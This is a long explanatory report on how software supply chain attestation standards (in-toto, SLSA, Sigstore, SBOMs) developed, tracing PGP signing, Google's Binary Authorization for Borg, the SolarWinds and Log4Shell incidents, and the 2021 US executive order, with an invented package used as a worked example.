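# How software supply chain attestation standards won adoption, and what that implies for AI

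## What a software attestation is, and four stages of adoption

A software attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about a software file, such as that a certain service built it from a certain version of the source code. Programs can check these statements automatically, so a company can in principle refuse to run software that lacks the right ones. Between 2019 and 2026, four efforts brought the idea from research papers and company practice into public software services, purchasing rules and law. They are in-toto, a framework that provides the common format for the statements; Sigstore, a free signing service; SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of graded rules for trustworthy builds; and the software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Attestations could also record how a company made an AI model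 or what an AI agent did, and their history in ordinary software is the main evidence on whether anyone would use them for that.

Software attestations are needed because most software contains code written by strangers. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. Developers fetch these components from registries, which are public services that distribute packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Registries mostly do not build the packages they distribute. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers build packages on their own machines or on rented services and upload the finished file, so the registry has no authoritative record of how it was produced.

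### One package from commit to install

An invented Python package, tidetable, calculates the times of high and low tide. Its maintainers keep the source code in a public repository, harbourtools/tidetable. A maintainer saves a bug fix as a new commit, a numbered snapshot of the code, and labels it version 2.4.0. The label triggers GitHub Actions, the project's build platform (the service that turns source code into a deliverable file). The platform fetches the commit, packs it into an artifact called tidetable-2.4.0.tar.gz and uploads that to PyPI. The next day, a programmer at a port authority runs an install command, which downloads the file to her machine.

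An attacker can tamper with a software release at several points. Someone with a stolen upload password can bypass the repository and the build platform and upload their own file as version 2.4.1. An intruder on the build platform can add code after the maintainers have reviewed the source. The operator of a mirror, a server that keeps copies of a registry's files, can swap one file for another. None of these attacks changes the repository, so even a reviewer who reads every line of it won't find them.

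A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing one byte of the file changes the fingerprint. If the programmer already knows the right digest, she can detect a file swapped on the mirror. But a digest does not show who published the file, as Kalu and Davis point out, and the attacker with the stolen password can supply a correct digest for his own malicious upload. A digital signature adds the signer's identity. The signer computes the digest and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

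SLSA's *Software attestations* describes a bare signature as a single bit of information, whose meaning the signer and verifier must agree on beforehand. It might mean "we made this file" or "this file is fit for use". An attestation states the meaning explicitly, and the signature covers that statement too.

### Inside an attestation

Here is a simplified attestation for the tidetable file. Real ones are longer and use a stricter notation.

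```
signature              release workflow of harbourtools/tidetable
statement
  subject
    name               tidetable-2.4.0.tar.gz
    digest             sha256: 7c1e...d09a
  predicateType        SLSA build provenance, version 1
  predicate
    build platform     GitHub Actions
    source repository  harbourtools/tidetable
    commit             4b8f21c
```

The subject identifies the artifact. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, only the digest is used to identify it and the name is optional, so the attestation still applies if somebody renames the file, but not if they change a byte of it. The predicate holds the claim, which here is provenance, a record of where the artifact came from and how the platform made it. A predicate can also hold other claims, such as the results of a vulnerability scan. The signature covers the whole statement. Tidetable's workflow uses keyless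 signing, in which the key exists for minutes and belongs to the workflow's login identity, so the maintainers don't have to guard a long-lived key.

A consumer's check, following SLSA's *Build*, comes to four steps:

1. Verify the signature, and confirm that it comes from a build platform the consumer has decided to trust.
2. Compute the digest of the downloaded file and compare it with the subject.
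3. Confirm that the predicate is of the expected type.
4. Compare the source repository and the other build settings with the ones the consumer expects for this package.

GitHub's command-line check once left out the third step. It succeeded if a file had any attestation, so a signed list of components would have been enough. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) announced that the command now looks for provenance unless the user asks for something else.

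For tidetable the programmer would run a separate tool, here with both web addresses shortened, on the model that PyPI's *Consuming attestations* gives:

```
pypi-attestations verify pypi
    --repository harbourtools/tidetable
    tidetable-2.4.0.tar.gz
```

She has to type the repository's name herself, and much of the protection depends on that. Suppose an attacker takes over a maintainer's PyPI account, copies the repository to harbourtoolz/tidetable, adds code that steals passwords, registers the copy as an official source and builds it on GitHub Actions. The resulting attestation has a genuine signature, a matching digest and the right type, but it names the wrong repository, which only a person or program that knows the right one will notice. SLSA explains more generally that expectations are tied to a package name, while provenance is tied to a particular file. A consumer can base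 her expectations for later versions on the first one she sees, or the maintainers can declare what to expect. The Go language avoids most of the problem by using the repository's address as the package name.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

If all four steps succeed, the programmer knows that her file is, byte for byte, what GitHub Actions recorded as the output of a build from commit 4b8f21c of the repository she expected, but not that the commit is harmless. If a maintainer, or a thief with the maintainer's GitHub login, had committed the password-stealing code to the real repository, the platform would have built it and signed an accurate attestation. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a valid signature shows only that somebody had access to an identity during the build, and that the user must still decide whether to trust that identity. The identity is not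 a person, and the open-source security foundation OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* says that build provenance does not try to link a package to a verified human. Other packages that tidetable relies on need their own attestations, since SLSA rates each artifact separately from its dependencies.

Users must also trust the build platform, because an intruder inside the build can obtain a genuine signature for a tampered file. SLSA (2026) describes how this happened in an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. An earlier workflow run had planted files in a cache that later builds shared, and the build exposed the workflow's signing identity. In principle, anyone can check a platform's attestation by rebuilding the package from source and comparing the results. Solarin and colleagues tried this across four registries, ignoring differences in packaging and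 other non-executable details. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published file, depending on the registry. They also found that provenance does not contain full instructions for a rebuild. Rebuilding can therefore support many attestations, but it cannot yet replace them.

### Ingredient lists and vendors' promises

SBOMs and attestations do different jobs, though people often mention them together. An SBOM for tidetable would list the calendar and mathematics libraries inside it, with their versions. When somebody discovers a flaw in the calendar library, the port authority can search its SBOMs and find out within minutes whether it is exposed. Provenance is a poor tool for that search because SLSA's format does not require a complete list of dependencies or their version numbers. An SBOM is not evidence of who built the file, and anybody can write one in a text editor.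 SLSA compares the SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the factory hygiene and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* describes how a developer can combine the two by attaching a signed SBOM to a build, so that the list becomes the content of an attestation about that one file.

A self-attestation form is something else again, despite the name. It is a document in which an officer of a vendor promises that the company follows certain development practices, and the US government came to ask its software suppliers for one. The form may carry a signature, but it contains no digest. A form from January would cover the file that the vendor ships in June, and no program could use it to tell that file from a tampered copy. Its force is legal, and it depends on somebody investigating the vendor. (Hardware engineers have a third use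 for the word, "remote attestation", in which a machine's hardware produces signed evidence of what the machine is running.)

### Generated, published, checked, required

It means little to say that a registry or a country "has adopted" attestations, because adoption can stop at any of four stages.

| Stage | What happens | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | The build platform creates and signs an attestation during the build | The release workflow signs one for version 2.4.0 |
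| Published | The registry stores the attestation and serves it with the file | PyPI offers it to anyone who downloads tidetable |
| Checked | Somebody compares the file and its attestation with what they expect | The programmer runs the command above |
| Required | A verification policy blocks the file if the attestation is missing or wrong | The port authority's servers refuse a version 2.4.1 that has none |

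GitHub says that generating attestations brings no security benefit until somebody verifies them. An unverified record of source and build can still help people debug a package or keep an inventory, but it does not stop an attack. A registry can verify attestations on upload, consumers can verify them on their own machines, or an independent monitor can do it. A registry that checks uploads protects all its users at once, but not against a break-in at the registry itself. A monitor's findings are of little use unless somebody acts on them.

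The first two stages can advance far ahead of the others because they take little effort and a few organisations can bring them about. PyPI's official publishing workflow for GitHub produces a basic attestation by default, so a maintainer can publish one without knowing it. Checking requires effort from every consumer, for every package. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard behind PyPI's attestations, leaves open whether uploads must have them and whether pip, the usual Python installer, should verify them. According to an undated page in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, neither pip nor its rival uv checks the publisher identities that a project can record in its list of approved packages. npm's *Viewing package provenance* shows that a package with provenance has a green check mark on its web page, but verification takes a separate command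 that works only after the packages are installed.

Requiring attestations is harder still while most packages lack them. Solarin and colleagues found one on the latest file of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but it counted only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, which excludes most of a registry. Programs often depend on packages that have not been updated for years, and a strict rule would reject those too.

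Even a much milder rule can block legitimate releases. Since November 2025 pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has offered a setting, off by default, that refuses a release only if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. When Santos-Grueiro switched it on in September 2026, 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones would not install. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. It was a 2023 security fix to semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, and a maintainer had published it by hand for users of an older version, which made it look like a theft in the registry's records. Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the setting, 37.1% had added exceptions to it. The rule is also easy to satisfy, because it checks how strong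 the evidence is but not whose it is. It flagged 17 malicious releases in a set of reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding their own evidence.

A company that owns the repository, the build platform and the servers can require all four stages at once. SLSA calls a single company the easiest place to apply its rules, because trust does not have to cross between organisations, and gives Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, as its case study. On a public registry, the maintainers, the registry and the installer's authors each control only part of the process, and the consumer who turns on a strict rule is the one whose installation fails.

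## Before 2020: signatures few people checked, and the first designs for build records

Registries offered signatures long before they offered attestations. Maintainers made them with PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program from the early 1990s, or with its free counterpart GPG. A developer quoted in Schlawack's *Signed packages* (2012) said that PyPI had accepted PGP signatures for about ten years, and it continued to do so until May 2023. Few people ever checked them. Before 2020, Google and a group of university researchers each designed a system that recorded how a file was made as well as who had signed it.

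### PGP on the registries

With PGP, the maintainer of tidetable would create a pair of keys and keep the private one safe for years, even as she changed laptops. She would send the public key to a keyserver, a public directory of keys, then sign each release and upload the signature next to the file. Before checking a signature, the programmer at the port authority would have to find that public key and confirm that it was really the maintainer's, since anyone can create a key with the maintainer's name on it.

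In 2023 PyPI's administrators reviewed the signatures that maintainers had uploaded over three years. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reported about 50,000 signatures from 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public keyservers. Nearly half of the others were also unusable, for instance because they had expired or carried no valid link to an identity. Users could meaningfully verify signatures with only 36% of the keys. Even if those keys had produced all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

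PyPI was an extreme case, but problems with keys were widespread. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, studied packages with at least five versions and found the following for 2023.

| Registry | Position on signing | Items signed | Signatures valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
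| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central's rule produced signatures, but more than a quarter of them failed the check. On both Maven Central and PyPI, over 99% of the failures came from a public key that was expired, missing or revoked, so a failed check almost never pointed to a tampered file. Schorlemmer and colleagues judged keys by their state when measured, so some of the expired ones had been valid on the day of release. But among the Maven files whose key eventually expired, maintainers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date, so those signatures had never been valid. Keys were also hard to find, since only four of the eight keyservers the researchers tried worked reliably.

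Docker Hub's tool blocked uploads of bad signatures and kept the keys in a service that ran alongside the registry. This removed the errors but required trust in that service. Hardly anyone used the tool, so making signing easier was not enough to make people sign. Registry policy mattered more. After PyPI removed signatures from its web pages in March 2018, the signing rate fell significantly. Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that, outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as the average to have later ones signed. They think this reflects the effort of getting started, though some maintainers may care more about signing than others.

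A user who found a working key still had to answer two questions, which a contributor to the draft *Package signing and verification process* set out on a Python mailing list: whether she trusted the key's owner, and whether that owner had anything to do with the package. PGP helps only with the first. If a real and honest developer who has never worked on tidetable signs it, the PGP signature is still valid.

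Linux distributions had an answer to this. A participant in the forum thread *PEP 458* explained that Debian publishes a keyring, a collection of its maintainers' public keys, and that anyone can check uploads against it. Debian's developers decide whose keys go in. Somebody objected in the same discussion that PyPI had no such gatekeeper. Anyone could register a package and start uploading, and no authority listed which key went with which name.

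The few people who did check had to keep such lists themselves. In 2016 Donald Stufft, the PyPI administrator who later announced the end of PGP support, knew of only one tool that verified PyPI's signatures: Debian's uscan, which looks for new versions of the software that Debian packages. The packager had to write the expected key into a configuration file by hand. Warsaw (2016), in *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, quotes Stufft as saying that when a check failed, Debian packagers often switched it off or pasted in the new key. Stufft also asked how Debian would know that a new key was legitimate if a project changed hands. Warsaw replied that uscan would report an error and he would have to work out the new credentials himself, which was "not wonderful" but still worth something to packagers who cared. Stufft (2016) thought the trust model was broken and PGP support was not worth keeping.

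PyPI supported GPG signatures for seven more years, then began to ignore new ones silently. Stufft conceded in 2023 that the burden of support was small, but every new feature that touched stored files had to allow for signatures that almost nobody could use. Some developers objected in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*. One argued that the low numbers were irrelevant, because a user who has confirmed a few developers' keys in person gets real protection for those developers' packages. Another said that PyPI had caused the low numbers, because its administrators had talked of removing signatures for so long that OpenStack, a large cloud-software project, had moved its own to a separate site. Both points are fair, but they describe a small group of expert users who could fetch signatures from elsewhere. They could also complain, with more reason, that PyPI removed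 its old signing method before it supported attestations.

### Google's check before a program runs

Google had meanwhile made verification compulsory on its own servers. Google (2019) described the system, Binary Authorization for Borg, in December 2019. Borg starts programs on Google's machines. According to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, it handles more than 4 billion containers a week, each a program packaged with what it needs to run. Google was worried about insider risk, the chance that an employee, or a thief with an employee's login, could quietly run a program that read users' data. The idea was already old by 2019, as Google had used the underlying technology for almost a decade when it announced a version for customers in Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*.

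Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a process that starts with code review. Most of Google's source code sits in one central repository, and at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. A build system then turns the source into a program in an environment that the employees who request builds cannot access. It also produces signed provenance that lists the sources, dependencies, build settings and digests of the output.

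When somebody asks Borg to start the program, Borg's central controller checks it against a policy that the owners of the service have written. By default the policy has three conditions:

- The container traces back, through its provenance, to source code that a person can read.
- That source came from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed it.
- Any settings supplied at launch went through the same review as code.

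If the job passes, the controller issues the certificate that the job needs to prove its identity to other Google services. A job that fails does not start, even if the employee who launched it is authorized to deploy software. The policy is itself code, so an insider cannot loosen it without a second person's approval.

Every service on Borg must have a policy, but the policy for a service that handles no sensitive data can require less or turn the check off. In an outage, an engineer can override the check with an emergency flag and a written justification. Doing so alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. A separate process looks at least once a day for running jobs that no longer comply. Open-source code is a larger gap, because Google often cannot apply the same review to every change that outside developers make. Google's provenance would show which version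 of tidetable went into a program, but not whether anyone had read the last commit.

Google could require all this because most of its teams already used the same repository, review process, build system and deployment system. It could add provenance in the shared build system and check it in the shared deployment system. Nobody had to find a key or ask whether its owner was entitled to release the program, because the signer was always Google's own build system. The people whose launches could be blocked also worked for the company that wanted the rule.

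Even so, Google had to persuade its teams to adopt the check. According to Google Cloud, the company first recruited a few service owners who wanted it, and made it mandatory only after they had tried it. It then found someone in each product team to take responsibility for the change. Lees and Chuvakin recall that Google began with a mode that only reported violations, and that operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually start with the rule switched on. Lees and Chuvakin also say that enforcing such rules is "a huge challenge" when teams use different tools, which is normal in open-source software.

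### in-toto's layout and links

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) designed in-toto (Latin for "as a whole") to work without a single owner of every step. Their USENIX Security paper, *in-toto*, argued that existing defences protected individual steps of a release but left the gaps between them open. Their example was Linux Mint, an operating system whose website attackers had used to redirect downloads to an altered disk image. Every package inside the image had a signature. The checksum on the website did not match the altered image, but users did not have to check it, and the attackers controlled about a hundred machines within a couple of hours.

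An in-toto project owner first writes a layout, a file that lists the steps of a release. For each step, the layout gives the keys of the people or machines allowed to perform it, the number of them that must agree, the expected command, and rules for which files may go in and come out. The owner gives the layout an expiry date and signs it. Whoever performs a step records the command they ran and the digests of all input and output files in a file called a link, and signs it.

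Suppose tidetable's maintainers had adopted in-toto in 2019. The package has a fast calculation routine, tides.c, which somebody must compile into a binary file, tides.so. The release has three steps: the maintainer tags the source, a build server compiles it, and a packaging server packs the result. The layout's rules for files look like this, in simplified form:

```
tag       creates    tides.c
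build     takes in   tides.c, same digest as the output of tag
          creates    tides.so
package   takes in   tides.so, same digest as the output of build
          creates    tidetable-2.4.0.tar.gz
```

The build server leaves tides.so in a shared folder for the packaging server to collect. An attacker who has broken into the folder, but has no signing keys, replaces the file with one that contains a back door. The packaging server notices nothing, packs it and signs its link. The three links now read:

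```
step      input             output                         signed by
tag       none              tides.c   3fa1                 maintainer
build     tides.c   3fa1    tides.so  5b72                 build server
package   tides.so  e09c    tidetable-2.4.0.tar.gz  c4d8   packaging server
```

When the programmer installs the package, her in-toto client first checks the owner's signature on the layout and its expiry date. It discards any link without a valid signature from a permitted key and confirms that each step still has enough links. Then it compares each step's inputs with the outputs of earlier steps. The tides.c used in the build matches the one the maintainer tagged. But the tides.so used in the package has digest e09c instead of the expected 5b72, so verification fails and the client rejects the package. An ordinary signature on the finished package would not have revealed the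 mismatch, because the packaging server would have signed whatever it had packed.

The attacker cannot repair the mismatch by editing the build server's link, since that would break its signature. If he has the packaging server's key, he can sign a link that lists 5b72 as the input and ship the bad file anyway. To catch this, the project owner can add an inspection to the layout, which is a check that the client runs itself. The client would unpack the package and compare the tides.so inside with the build server's output. If the attacker has the build server's key, he can put the back door in during the build and every digest will match. The owner can defend against this by requiring two or more independent builders to report the same output, which works only if their builds produce identical files. Someone who steals the owner's key can write a new layout and control everything, so Torres-Arias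 and colleagues advise owners to keep that key offline.

### Thirty past incidents, and the first users

To test the design, Torres-Arias and colleagues collected 30 supply chain incidents from January 2010 to January 2019 and checked whether three existing in-toto set-ups would have exposed each one. One set-up belonged to Datadog, a company that monitors other companies' servers. Another checked packages for Debian, and the third protected Kubesec, a tool for finding unsafe settings in server software.

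The researchers judged that all three set-ups would have caught the 23 incidents in which nobody had stolen a signing key. They counted the other seven as involving a stolen key, though for NotPetya, the 2017 attack that spread through accounting software, this was an assumption. All three set-ups would still have stopped two of the seven. One was malware signed with a stolen Apple developer certificate, which no layout would have listed, and the other was a malicious upload to PyPI whose contents did not match the project's source.

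The three set-ups differed only on the remaining five attacks. Kubesec's, which did not require several parties to agree on any step, would have missed all five. Debian's required several independent rebuilds to match. It would have caught a break-in at Red Hat and the attack on CCleaner, a clean-up tool whose tampered version had over 2 million downloads, but not the three attacks that took place after the build. Datadog's would have caught all five. In total, Kubesec's would have caught 25 of the 30 attacks (83%), Debian's 27 (90%) and Datadog's all 30.

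The designers made these judgments themselves, on paper and after the event. They assumed that each victim had written an accurate layout and that its customers' software enforced it. They also excluded malicious developers and assumed that attackers had not broken into developers' own machines. The figures are therefore best read as upper limits, and the differences between the set-ups are more informative than the 100%.

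Datadog's deployment was the most complete. The company wanted to release plug-ins for its monitoring program, the Agent, as soon as they were ready, without having to trust the automated system that built and published them. *Secure publication of Datadog Agent integrations with TUF and in-toto* (Kuppusamy, 2019) described the result. A developer signs the source code with a hardware key that needs a PIN and a physical touch. Automated systems then build and sign the package. The Agent on the customer's machine unpacks it, checks that the files are exactly the ones the developer signed, and refuses to install them if they aren't. Customers see no difference unless something is wrong. Torres-Arias and colleagues found that the check added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation and that in-toto's records took up about 19% of the storage in Datadog's repository.

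in-toto has no means of its own to deliver the owner's public key to users, or to replace it after a theft. For that Datadog used The Update Framework, or TUF, which protects the servers that distribute software. TUF adds another layer of signed records to the repository, divides authority among several keys and keeps the most important ones offline. An intruder on the server then cannot swap the in-toto keys for his own, or pass off an old version as the latest. Kuppusamy considered neither system sufficient without the other.

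The other early users had not gone as far. in-toto's news page lists Kubesec's use in February 2019 as a test deployment and Debian's installation check that June as a conference demonstration. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source server software, reviewed in-toto that year. Its *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019) lists only one public case study from a company, Datadog.

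### What stood in the way of wider use

Like Google, Datadog controlled both signing and verification. It signed its plug-ins, ran the repository, and wrote the program that checked the plug-ins on customers' machines, so it could ship the first trusted keys inside that program. A volunteer maintainer would have had to buy hardware keys, run a TUF repository, and persuade users to install a verifier. Keyservers were the only free public service available. In 2019 a project that wanted signed build records had to run its own infrastructure, though Sigstore later took over issuing and recording short-lived keys.

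There was also no common way to state a claim. An in-toto link had a fixed format, but its meaning depended on the layout. A step that one project called "build" might be called "compile" in another, or be split in two, and only the project owner knew which servers should have run it. A company with 500 dependencies would have needed 500 layouts and 500 owners' keys, and could not have written a single rule such as "accept only packages built from their public source on a platform we trust". Google had such a rule, but it worked only inside Google. Later, in-toto's attestation format and SLSA, which adopted key concepts from Google's system, supplied the shared vocabulary.

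The early adopters also had reasons that few others shared. Google worried about insider attacks, and automated checks replaced some of the manual work it had to do to show that its financial systems complied with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounts. Datadog wanted to ship plug-ins faster. Maintainers on PyPI had no auditors, and users installed their packages whether or not they were signed. Maven Central required maintainers to provide PGP signatures, but it didn't require any record of the build. Most companies that bought software had not yet thought to ask their suppliers how they built it.

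## 2020 to 2021: SolarWinds, Log4Shell and the US executive order

The US government began to ask software suppliers for SBOMs and attestations in 2021, after Russian intelligence had used updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, to get into federal networks. The company's Orion software monitors an organisation's servers and network equipment. President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity five months after the breach was discovered. In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library, set off a second emergency. The two incidents exposed different weaknesses, and SBOMs and attestations existed before either, though people often credit the incidents with bringing them into use.

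### A valid signature on altered code

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, dates the first break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019 and attributes it to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders studied the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into a build. They then put a back door into versions of Orion released between March and June 2020, without ever changing the source code repository.

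*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, explains how the attackers inserted the back door. A hidden program on the build server waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a version that contained the back door, and restored the original when the build finished. The attackers took care not to make the build fail or show new warnings, which might have alerted a developer. Anyone who reviewed the repository, or inspected the server between builds, would have seen only SolarWinds' own code.

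SolarWinds then signed the result, as it signed every release. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by the security company FireEye, shows SolarWinds's signature, dated 24 March 2020, on the component with the back door. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds. The back door lay idle for up to two weeks after installation before it contacted the attackers. FireEye exposed it only in December, after investigating a theft from its own servers and tracing it to an Orion update.

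The number of victims depends on what one counts. Krebs on Security (2020) reported SolarWinds' first figures: about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 might have installed an altered version. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the back door. Some of the others had never installed the update or ran it on a server without internet access, and the attackers ignored most of the rest. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* cites a White House official who counted about 100 private organisations and nine federal agencies. BNN Bloomberg's *SolarWinds says Russian group likely took data during cyber attack* notes that this count covers a wider group than SolarWinds' estimate, because it includes victims whom the same attackers reached by other means.

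### What would have exposed the swap

Provenance from the build server would probably not have helped. Suppose the same hidden program had been on the server that compiles tidetable's calculation routine. The server fetches commit 4b8f21c, the program replaces tides.c with a false copy for a few seconds, and the server compiles that copy. The server then signs a statement that it built tides.so from commit 4b8f21c. The signature is valid, the digest matches the delivered file, and the statement names the expected commit. Recording the digest of tides.c would help only if the server recorded it while the false copy was in place. An in-toto client normally records its inputs before the build command starts, when the false copy is not yet there.

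A second server, building the same commit out of the attackers' reach, would have revealed the problem:

```
builder      commit     tides.so
server A     4b8f21c    e09c
server B     4b8f21c    5b72
```

Two servers have built different files from the same commit. Each server's record is in order on its own, but an in-toto layout that requires the files to match would block the release. This check requires a reproducible build, in which the same source and settings always produce the same bytes. Otherwise, the two files would differ every time.

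Reproducible Builds (2021), a project that promotes the technique, quotes David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation as saying he knew of "only one strong countermeasure" in the longer term: verified reproducible builds. Torres-Arias (2020) replied in a mailing-list thread that Wheeler had started, *Attack on SolarWinds could have been countered by reproducible builds*, that reproducibility is not enough if nobody checks the files. In January, Cappos (2021) asked in *How could we accelerate deployment of verified reproducible builds?* for signed proof that the rebuild had taken place and matched, because an attacker with inside access would otherwise skip the rebuild.

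Few products could be checked this way at the time. In *Attack on SolarWinds could have been countered by reproducible builds*, Levsen (2020) could name only one that people could meaningfully verify, the disk image of the Tails operating system, and thought there were probably some Android apps too. Orion's source code was also not public, so only SolarWinds, or someone it gave the code to, could have done the second build.

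Some of in-toto's supporters went further. *In the Shadow of SolarWinds, in-toto Releases its First Major Version* (DeLong, 2021) quotes a consulting firm's view that Datadog's set-up would "likely have stopped the SolarWinds attack dead in its tracks". But Datadog's customers receive the same files that the developer signed. Orion's customers received compiled code, which they could not compare with the source in that way. Robert Beverly, who oversaw in-toto's grant at the National Science Foundation, told ProPublica that in-toto would have reduced the damage to some extent, but that nobody could know how much.

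SolarWinds declined to speculate about in-toto, but its own repairs followed similar reasoning. It began building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a later version of the system, which deletes each build machine after use and produces a signed record of every step. The company verifies those records before it releases anything.

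Plain build provenance would have been more useful against the attack on Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover. *Software Supply Chain Integrity*, a paper Brewer submitted to the US government for Google, attributes that early 2021 attack to stolen credentials for uploading a package. The attackers' file did not come from the expected build, so a customer who required provenance would have had reason to reject it.

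### Log4Shell: who has the component?

Java programs use Log4j to log events. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Nobody had tampered with Log4j, so even perfect provenance would only have confirmed that the vulnerable files were genuine.

Organisations needed to know which of their programs contained the Log4j library. Often they had not chosen it themselves, because it came inside a product they had bought or a component of that product. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* described the Log4j flaws as "broadly present" in public and private networks while federal agencies were still helping to find them.

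People can answer that question with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. Five months earlier, the US Department of Commerce had published a specification for SBOMs, *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). It set seven data fields: the supplier, name and version of each component, any other identifiers, what the component is part of, who wrote the SBOM, and when. The specification came out of an open process that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, had run since 2018. The NTIA chaired the discussions, and participants from many industries drafted the documents.

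Suppose the port authority has bought berthplan, an invented program that assigns ships to berths. A simplified SBOM for it, with all seven fields, could look like this:

```
SBOM author   Quayside Software
timestamp     2 November 2021

supplier     component    version   identifier          included in
Quayside     berthplan    5.1       QS-0051             -
Inkwell      reportkit    3.0       reportkit@3.0       berthplan
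Apache       log4j-core   2.14.1    log4j-core@2.14.1   reportkit
```

The port authority has never heard of reportkit, which prints the berth schedules, but it finds the problem at once by searching the list for log4j-core. Proving that a program does not contain Log4j is harder. The Department of Commerce pointed out that an organisation needs complete or nearly complete lists to "prove the negative", but its own minimum required only the top-level components, with enough detail to trace the rest. If Quayside's list had stopped at reportkit, the search would have found nothing. Under the specification, authors therefore had to mark where their knowledge ended, and readers had to treat a list as incomplete unless it was marked as complete.

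A product can contain a flawed component and still be safe from the flaw, because the program may never run the faulty part or the compiler may have removed it. The Department therefore recommended a companion statement called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), in which a supplier declares whether a flaw affects its product. The Department also left a gap for online services. Because their customers do not run the software themselves, it recommended only that cloud providers confirm they keep an SBOM internally.

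An SBOM had to be in a format that programs can read, and the Department accepted three. SPDX (Software Package Data Exchange), from the Linux Foundation, grew out of efforts to track open-source licences. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, grew out of efforts to find vulnerable components. The third was SWID tags, which identify installed software. Some commenters wanted a single format, but the Department answered that the government might not be the best judge of competing standards, and that computers convert easily between them. SPDX became an international standard in September 2021, and SiliconANGLE (2022) lists Intel, Microsoft and VMware among its users. CycloneDX later became a standard of Ecma International. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) dropped SWID tags because few tools used them.

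The 2021 version encouraged authors to sign their SBOMs and include a digest of each component, but neither was part of the minimum. An SBOM could therefore meet the specification while referring to a product only by name and version, so it was not necessarily an attestation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added both elements in 2026.

### What Executive Order 14028 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. Section 4, as printed in the Federal Register (2021), deals with the software supply chain. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure development for the government's suppliers. Among other things, the guidance had to cover:

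- separate build environments and multi-factor login
- accurate, up-to-date records of the provenance of code and components
- an SBOM for each product, which the buyer receives directly or finds on a public website
- evidence of secure practices, for buyers who request it
- attesting that the supplier follows those practices
- attesting, as far as practicable, to the integrity and provenance of open-source code in the product

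Section 4 of the order does not mention signatures or digests. A supplier could keep provenance in its own files, and "attesting" could mean either a signed statement from a build platform or a letter from an executive. The order was most precise about SBOMs, for which it specified the document, the recipient and the means of delivery.

The US Department of Commerce's *Progress in Implementing Section 4 of Executive Order 14028* (2022) lists what the agencies had done a year later. The main tasks were these:

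| Task | Responsible | Deadline | Position in May 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect proposals for standards and tools | NIST | 30 days | Workshop on 2 and 3 June 2021 |
| Define "critical software" | NIST | 45 days | Published June 2021 |
| Set minimum elements for an SBOM | Commerce, with NTIA | 60 days | Published 12 July 2021 |
| Recommend minimum standards for testing source code | NIST | 60 days | Published 9 July 2021 |
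| Draft supply chain guidelines | NIST | 180 days | Published 28 October 2021 |
| Issue guidance on secure development | NIST | 90 days after the draft guidelines | Framework published 4 February 2022 |
| Make agencies apply it to new purchases | Office of Management and Budget | 30 days after the guidance | Still consulting companies |
| Propose contract terms for suppliers | Homeland Security | 1 year | In progress |
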